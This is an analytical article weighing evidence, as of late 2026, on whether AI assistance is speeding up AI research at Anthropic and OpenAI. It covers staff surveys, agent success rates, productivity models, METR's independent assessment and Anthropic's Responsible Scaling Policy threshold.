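Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, the company sampled 20% of its activity each week in July, and an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Claude was therefore rating its own contribution. A new version of the agent, or a change in how staff write about their work, could change the index even if the work itself stayed the same. Automation can also create new tasks for people, such as checking what the AI has done, and an index that missed these would overstate AI's share. Anthropic compared the tasks with those from January and found no increase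 in entirely new work for humans.

The index is hard to convert into speed. Suppose the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of staff time and now takes none, while everything else takes as long as before. The same staff would get through 1.35 times as much work (1/0.74). If Claude also halved the time that people spend on the 64% of work at AL3, the index would still be 26%, but the staff would get through 2.4 times as much work as before.

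### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI also estimates how often its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to OpenAI's November report. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The gains in researchers' time may be larger than these figures suggest. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. At a 23% success rate, the task takes her 2.8 hours on average, so delegating barely helps. At 46% it takes 2.1 hours, about 1.4 times as fast as doing it by hand. The half-hour is illustrative, and checking can take much longer. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that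 work that appears finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. The September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 72% of technical questions, but at only 35% of training-run launches and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve finished models. The September report sorted the work using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks, which range from deciding what to work on to communicating results. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

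Anthropic reported that Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions on its most open-ended problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The gap between this figure and OpenAI's 35% doesn't show that Anthropic's agents are better, because Anthropic sorted sessions by how open-ended they were, OpenAI sorted tasks by length, and each company used its own AI judge.

Where the ideas came from may matter more than any of these rates. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that the researchers responsible for pre-training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One said that his idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a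 change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the main ideas for both models. If these accounts are accurate, AI contributed to OpenAI's models before the autumn of 2026 mostly by helping to carry out human ideas faster.

To test judgement directly, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Since Anthropic picked moments where the researcher had gone wrong, the test can't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, but it is some evidence that newer models choose better than older ones.

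### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour project coding and the other half choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the project takes 25 hours, and she gets 1.6 times as much done. Even if the coding took no time, the project would take 20 hours, and she would get only twice as much done. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into a version of it when Claude produced more code and human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

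The limit of two assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of code. Kwa points out that this can't be right if Anthropic's eightfold increase consists of useful code. With a fixed amount per project, twice as many projects would need only twice as much code. So either much of the extra code is worth little, or engineers are using it in place of other work, such as running a quick test instead of thinking a question through.

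Kwa uses a standard economic model in which a researcher combines code with other work and divides her time to get the most done. He assumes researchers spent half their time coding before AI. The table applies the model to an eightfold increase in code, under several assumptions about how easily code can replace other work.

| How easily code replaces other work | Speed of coding that gives 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
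|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | None, since code can at most double | | At most 2× |
| With difficulty | 23× | 17% | 2.7× |
| In proportion to its original share of time | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| Easily | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

Total output hardly changes between the last three rows. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up is enough, because researchers spend more of their time coding. Kwa thinks a speed-up of 23 times is already implausible, so he doubts that code is a worse substitute than the second row assumes.

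The estimate is much more sensitive to how useful the extra code is. In METR's 2025 experiment, the ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.8 reduces it to 4.4, and total output becomes 2.1 times what it was instead of 2.8 times. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that around half of it might have very little value. On those figures, researchers would write about 2.7 times as much useful code and get 1.6 times as much done overall.

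Kwa responds to the point about length by noting that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, so the rise from 2.5 to 8 times since then is unlikely to come mainly from longer programs. This is a good answer on length but a weaker one on value, because people are more tempted to write unneeded code when it takes less effort. His central estimate is about 2.5 times, for coding agents alone.

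### From faster researchers to faster models

A gain in researchers' productivity still has to be converted into a pace of AI progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, works through the conversion. It responds to the fourfold gain reported in the staff survey in Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview.

Redwood first gives the claim a precise meaning. A fourfold uplift would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy with its AI tools or with no AI and staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It then estimates the speed of algorithmic research as

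uplift^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45.

With compute unchanged, a fourfold uplift makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. The calculation assumes that AI doesn't speed up the larger training runs, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast (⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓).

The exponents are guesses. Redwood considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for the labour term, and the table shows how much they matter.

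| Researcher uplift | Overall pace, exponent 0.3 | Overall pace, exponent 0.55 | Overall pace, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55× (Redwood's own guess for Mythos) | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| 2× (the limit when code can't replace other work) | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.4× |
| 2.8× (Kwa, if all the code is useful) | 1.2× | 1.5× | 1.7× |
| 4× (the staff survey) | 1.3× | 1.75× | 2.1× |
| 5.3× | 1.4× | 2× | 2.5× |

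Because research also needs compute, there is a much lower limit on how far faster coding can speed it up. If researchers spend half their time coding and each project needs a fixed amount of code, even infinitely fast coding would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. This estimate applies only when the speedup first arrives, before ideas get harder to find.

Anthropic wrote in its documentation that doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood is very sceptical of this and puts the requirement at around five, while a model from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, implies about eight. In Redwood's formula, a requirement of 40 would mean a labour exponent of about 0.25, just below Redwood's plausible range. Anthropic may believe that compute limits research very tightly, or its survey may measure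 something much looser than Redwood's definition, so that a reported fourfold gain speeds up research far less than staff working four times as fast would.

### What staff say about their own speed

People can mean several things when they say that AI makes them four times as productive. Suppose an engineer uses AI to do in a 40-hour week what would have taken her 160 hours by hand. If all of that work counts, her uplift is four. But if 100 of the 160 hours are for charts and small tools that she would never have made without AI, only 60 hours' worth is work she would have done anyway. Her real uplift is then 1.5, plus the value of the extra charts and tools.

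Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later described a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff. They compared their output with Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless. The median answer was four times as much output. The question's wording deals with part of the problem, but Anthropic still expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower. Redwood believed that the employees who had thought carefully about the question would put it closer to 1.5 times.

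There is good reason to distrust such answers, because the developers in METR's 2025 experiment thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Models have improved greatly since then, and many of those developers had little practice with AI, but no comparable trial shows whether developers using 2026 tools have the same bias.

Surveys can also mislead when companies use them to argue that AI can do little. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and cited a survey of how staff used the model. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted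 a missing answer as a negative one.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had better evidence from its own evaluations and from the months since the model's release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this conclusion does not cover Mythos Preview.

OpenAI asked its researchers about trade-offs instead. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months, or, in a separate question, 30% of the team's compute. Someone who would accept the headcount trade believes that 60% of the team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, an uplift of about 1.7. That figure is much closer to Redwood's guess than to four, although Redwood considers extra people less valuable than the same people working faster.

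The two answers also give a rough idea of how much compute matters. They are consistent if the exponents in Redwood's formula are about 0.4 for labour and 0.6 for compute, in which case agents make research about 1.2 times as fast. These figures are imprecise because the respondents were guessing about a situation they had never faced. But a choice between agents and colleagues is easier to think about than how fast one would have worked without AI.

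### Real tasks and benchmark forecasts

Naam's case against benchmark forecasts is also based on success rates on real tasks. *The Real World vs the Graphs* finds that AI at OpenAI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, a figure Naam had already raised to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The equivalent at Google, which published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model, is about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google, or roughly nine and six hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario, an influential 2025 forecast of rapid automation, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

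Part of this gap arises because METR's task lengths are the times that generally skilled programmers need, and specialists in their own field can be up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges that METR and the forecasters expected some difference for this reason. If the difference in speed accounts for a full factor of ten, the remaining gap is three- to fourfold, which is seven or eight months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

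Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, since a constant gap would not affect the question of acceleration. We can roughly check this claim using OpenAI's published success rates. If we take the middles of its two ranges as 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit the same kind of curve that METR uses, we get these horizons.

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
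|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The estimate for October agrees with Naam's 16 minutes, and the 80% horizon grows as slowly as he says. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the benchmarks. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% figures are far below the range of those points, so they are much less certain than the others. The same data can therefore support either side, depending on the success rate chosen.

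The success rate that matters for research depends on how much harm a failure would do. If a researcher can check a result in minutes and run several agents on the same problem, a 50% success rate saves a lot of time. If an error could ruin an expensive training run, even 80% is too low. This may help explain why OpenAI's agents can already take over much of the monitoring of training runs while people still decide what to train.

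## The 2026 claim that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on records that Anthropic had kept private. The report is the most direct evidence so far of self-acceleration at any company. METR argues that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, that no other change looks large enough to explain most of it, and that AI's help with research is therefore probably the main cause. Critics tend to accept some of these claims and dispute the others.

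### Access and redactions

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what they could see. It includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, counts of code changes, and data on efficiency, staff, training compute and agent spending. METR's staff also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which left out the most sensitive topics. They met often with two Anthropic researchers who METR believes know more than anyone else there about measuring the acceleration. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information because it was too sensitive.

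In exchange, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on what Anthropic had cut. METR warns that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal, in a text that appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

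Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". This concern is reasonable, but it means that the public evidence is thinnest on the most disputed question, what caused the speed-up.

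Readers may also wonder how independent the assessment was. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates but accepts access to their models. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which may have given it a reason to want to look fast. But McCandlish said that the work with METR began earlier in the year. A finding of dangerous acceleration could also bring regulation.

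Later assessments may be easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports a separate arrangement from October, under which six METR employees work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited cuts to protect information such as customer data and some details of model design.

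### A pace of 29 points a year

METR's main public evidence is that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. Anthropic's April estimate was nearly the same, at 1.86 times, but it rested almost entirely on Mythos Preview, while METR's data include many more models.

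The new data include three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. The result depends heavily on these models, because without them the scores fit a single jump at Mythos Preview. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concludes that outsiders can see the acceleration only when they count the models that companies haven't released.

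METR draws a more cautious conclusion than the statistics alone suggest. It estimates that the current pace is about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, but says it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The claim covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can mark. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's team also had some internal disagreements.

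METR says that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate. Most of the staff on the project changed their minds in favour of the claim after seeing the internal evidence. That is some evidence for the claim, since they saw the most data, but outsiders can't check whether the data justified the change.

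### Other ways to draw the line

Dprkay worried that METR's trend lines made the chart look more conclusive than the data were, and had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart in several ways. The table compares some of those versions with the other published estimates.

| How the analyst reads the data | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's estimate, including the newest unreleased models | 1.9× |
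| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without those models | 1.7× |
| A jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope from then on | 1.63× |
| A jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope ten weeks later | 1.69× |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4× |
| Public models only, with a jump at Mythos Preview | about 1× |

When the unreleased models are included, a jump at Mythos Preview lowers the estimated speed-up but does not remove it. Anthropic estimated the jump at 5.8 points. Subtracting that from a year's gain of 29 points leaves about 23, which is still 1.5 times the old pace.

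The trends also conflict if we separate the model families. Dprkay found that the Opus models since late 2025 have gained about 35 points a year and the larger Mythos models 27 to 29. The two trends can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. Dprkay partly explains the difference by saying that Anthropic can now train Opus models on the output of Mythos models, which lets them catch up. If so, some of the Opus gain is temporary, and a line fitted to Opus models alone would overestimate the lasting pace.

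Dprkay guesses that the pace is now about double but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. That would mean Anthropic's progress is still speeding up, whereas fitting a single line from October 2025 assumes the pace changed once and then held steady. METR also mentions signs that some growth rates have risen again recently. With so few models and such wide error bars, the data can't distinguish a steady doubling from a pace that rose from 1.5 to 2 times, and dprkay accepts that the whole pattern could be noise.

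### Easy tests and a slow starting point

The AECI could also exaggerate the improvement in Anthropic's models. Its tests suit the work that AI learns fastest, so a doubling on the index may be a much smaller change on work with no clear right answer. METR lists this among the main reasons it might be overestimating the speed-up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had already raised the related problem in the spring that Anthropic may train more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally than for those Epoch chooses. This suspicion fits the public models' results to some extent, since Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 scored lower on Epoch's index than a 1.86-fold pace implied.

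Training for benchmarks would explain the speed-up only if Anthropic had started doing much more of it around October 2025. If Anthropic had always trained for the same tests, its scores would have been inflated in both periods, and the ratio between the two slopes would have stayed about the same. But METR also points out that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in the models' effects outside the laboratory.

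A slow starting point would also inflate the ratio, and METR thinks Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If the normal pace were 18 points a year instead of 15, a pace of 29 would be a 1.6-fold speed-up. But the best public scores across the industry have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so Anthropic's earlier pace of 15 was not slow by comparison. The two indices use different benchmarks, so this comparison is loose, but it suggests that a slow start accounts for only part of the doubling.

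### Ruling out training compute

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. This is probably the best supported of its claims about causes, because it had Anthropic's own compute figures, which outside analysts lack.

The recent trend rises about 14 points a year faster than the old one. At about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute, explaining that difference by compute would take roughly three extra doublings a year, multiplying yearly compute growth by about eight. If Anthropic's training compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would have had to start growing about fortyfold a year, which someone with the company's records would be unlikely to miss.

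Dprkay raises the narrower question of whether METR's wording, which rules out faster growth in training compute, also rules out a one-off jump at Mythos Preview. That model was much better than Claude Opus 4.7, which came out shortly afterwards. METR's statement and the scores could both hold if Mythos Preview was on the old compute trend and the later Opus models were well below it. Better algorithms would then explain why Mythos Preview was so strong, and less training compute would explain why Opus 4.7 was weaker. Anthropic's compute figures could settle this, but they are confidential.

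METR's statement also covers only training compute. Compute for experiments is a separate input, and Anthropic could have increased it without changing the training trend. METR looked at experiment compute as a possible limit on future progress, but its published conclusions don't include an estimate of how much of the past speed-up came from an increase in it.

### Hiring and late gains from reinforcement learning

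Anthropic has also been hiring. Dprkay counted 11 researchers quoted by METR, two of whom mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. A third researcher favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted. Some of the people closest to the work therefore don't think AI was the main cause.

Hiring alone is unlikely to double the pace, however. Suppose that the number of researchers had been doubling every year and then began to quadruple, while compute for experiments kept tripling. If labour and compute count equally, research input would grow 3.5-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and algorithms would improve about 40% faster, though the full effect would take years to arrive. Doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve at least twice as fast. Dprkay guesses that the real number of capability researchers grows only 1.5-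 to 2-fold a year. A few exceptional hires could have a disproportionate effect, though, and outsiders have no good way to measure that.

Another possibility is that Anthropic's gains in late 2025 came from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's had in 2024. Epoch AI found that reasoning models drove the earlier break in the public scores, and OpenAI set most of the records in the year that followed. If Anthropic made full use of the same methods a year later, its progress would also have sped up a year later. The two speedups were about the same size, 1.85-fold for the industry in 2024 and 1.9-fold for Anthropic.

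The timing supports this explanation for the start of the speed-up. The tools researchers used in spring 2025 could have affected that autumn's models, but at that point Anthropic had only just released a preview of Claude Code. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

But late gains from reasoning models can't easily explain the whole year's extra progress. Anthropic had already been improving as fast as the industry did after reasoning models arrived, which is hard to explain if the company had missed most of the benefit. Its Opus models were only two to four points behind the industry trend between late 2025 and May 2026. Closing that gap would add at most four points to a year's progress, but the AECI gained about 14 points more than usual.

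Anthropic could also have gone further with reinforcement learning than its competitors had, which would raise its pace without any catching up. Dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already takes so much of training compute that its share may be unable to double again. If reinforcement learning was the main cause, Anthropic's pace should therefore fall back in 2027, whereas if AI's help was the main cause, the pace should hold or rise as the models improve.

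### The case for crediting AI

METR's staff believe that AI explains most of the present speed-up, and their rough guess is 80%. If the pace is twice the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. Over METR's whole range, from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, the same calculation gives between 1.2 and 2.1.

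Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research is therefore compatible with METR's finding. Anthropic was comparing its progress with what it would have been without AI, while METR's factor of two comes from comparing the present with the past. The calculation assumes that progress without AI would have been at least as fast as before. If new staff and chips had not made up for ideas getting harder to find, progress without AI would have slowed, and AI would account for more of the current pace.

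In interviews, Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal Slack polls, staff reported a twelvefold uplift by October, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR gave the polls little weight because people put little effort into their answers and because individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains.

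Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the twelvefold figure more seriously, because a separate calculation gives a similar number. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. She starts from METR's estimate and works backwards to the help that researchers must be getting:

- Capability grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms sped up, they must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. To allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
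- Researchers need compute for experiments as well as time. If the two matter equally, research labour must rise by the square of that factor, so by 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, researchers need still more help to keep up the same pace, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra uses "uplift" in the strict sense, as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have got the same effect by hiring more people, no matter how many.

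The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. If labour mattered less than compute, with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, a 2.5- to threefold speed-up in algorithms would require an uplift of 21 to 39, while an exponent of 0.7 would require only 4 to 5. Almost any answer from the staff would therefore have matched some plausible version of the calculation. Cotra also calls her figure very uncertain.

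The same arithmetic can also be used against METR's conclusion, since anyone who finds a tenfold uplift unbelievable has a reason to doubt that the pace has doubled, or that AI is the cause. Redwood Research reasoned this way in April, when it found a fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview very unlikely and guessed that the uplift was 1.55-fold. According to Mowshowitz, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

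Even so, the polls may be useful if staff exaggerate by about the same factor each time. The reported uplift tripled, from 4 with Mythos Preview in March to 12 in October. Tripling Redwood's guess of 1.55 gives a real uplift of about 4.7. Under Redwood's formula, that makes algorithmic research 2.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.9 times as fast, the same as METR's estimate from the AECI. The exact match is partly luck. The October figure came from quick polls, so staff may have exaggerated by a different factor than in March. But the calculation shows that progress could have doubled even if staff were wrong about a twelvefold gain.

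Timing is a bigger problem for the case than the polls. If better tools take about six months to affect finished models, the uplift of October 2026 can't have caused progress that the AECI had already recorded by then. The models of late 2025 and early 2026 were developed when AI helped much less. So if the pace doubled in October 2025 and has stayed there, some other cause must have produced the initial speed-up and then faded just as AI's help grew enough to replace it, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence. A pace that rose gradually during 2026, as dprkay suggests, fits the growth of AI's help better.

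The lag may also be shorter than six months, since some improvements don't need a new training run. Dprkay expects help with pre-training to take three to six months longer to show up than help with later training, but doesn't know how much each stage contributed.

Mowshowitz and Cotra both think the unpublished evidence makes the case stronger. Mowshowitz argues that the published AECI figures are only the part of the case METR could show, and that METR is implying it has a better one. Some of METR's reasons for crediting AI are in the redacted part. But METR also says that researchers on both sides are very unsure how to fit the evidence together, and at least one Anthropic researcher who saw the work from the inside preferred another explanation. The unpublished evidence may therefore be better than the public evidence but still not conclusive.

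### Whether the speed-up will continue

METR looked for obstacles that might hold back progress over the next twelve months, including shortages of ideas, data, or compute for training or experiments. It found no evidence of a significant one. But its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it has little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the public version.

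The cost of AI labour could become one such obstacle. Dprkay estimates from OpenAI's published chart that researchers at the 90th percentile of spending were using about $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, and that this had doubled in about five weeks. At the prices customers pay, that is about $1.9 million over a year of 250 working days. If the company's real cost is a tenth of that, or about $190,000, three more doublings would raise it to $1.5 million. At the same rate of growth, that would take less than four months. Cheaper models and less wasteful use would delay the problem, though dprkay thinks perhaps only by a few months.

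Mowshowitz and Cotra are more worried that there will be no obstacle. Mowshowitz says that a simple extrapolation from METR's result leads to full recursive self-improvement within about a year, and Cotra says it leads to superintelligence in about the same time. Mowshowitz adds that other evidence points the same way. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads, and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

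These extrapolations assume that the speed-up will compound, with each gain in capability producing a larger one. A doubled pace doesn't show this, because a feedback gain of 0.5 would also make the pace climb for several years and then settle at about double. METR reads the same data more carefully, saying only that there is a significant risk of further acceleration.

### Anthropic's own threshold

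Anthropic has committed itself in advance to a definition of dramatic acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage risks as its models become more capable. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI's automation of research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

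Anthropic's statements moved towards this threshold over about three months.

| When | Where | What Anthropic said about its pace |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without it |
| September 2026 | Documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 | A speed-up of at least 1.5× |
| By early November 2026 | Documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | A speed-up of about 1.7× |
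| Early November 2026 | Filing for its share sale | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |

The pace may not have risen as much in three months as the figures did. The August statement compares progress with what it would have been without AI, while the 1.7 comes from comparing Anthropic's recent AECI growth with its past growth. METR's higher figure of 1.9 came from adding newer models to the same kind of comparison. Some of the increase in the figures therefore comes from better measurement, and some probably from faster progress.

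Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's estimate is just under 2, but its interval extends to 2.8. Counting only statistical error, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%. The policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, so the company could meet the threshold before it has measured a full doubling.

The phrase "fastest sustained rate" sets a harder threshold than the earlier average METR used for comparison, because Anthropic's best stretch must have been at least as fast as its average. If the company once sustained 18 points a year, it would have to reach 36 to double its pace, and the present 29 would be only 1.6 times the old record. The answer depends on how long a fast stretch must last to count as sustained, since one good model can make a short period look fast.

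Anthropic's policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the speed-up, which is easier to show than METR's own claim. Even people who think that reinforcement learning or hiring contributed more would probably accept it. The dispute over the 80% therefore matters a great deal for forecasts but much less for whether the policy applies, which is more likely to depend on the size of the speed-up.

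This threshold also comes well before full automation, at the stage that METR thought the February risk report had overlooked. According to METR's list of updates, it published a review of the August report's section on automated research on the same day as its assessment of Anthropic's pace.

McCandlish said on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy and what new safety measures it will take. Figures on hiring, experiment compute and reinforcement learning since 2024 would be the most useful addition, because outsiders can't yet rule those out as causes.
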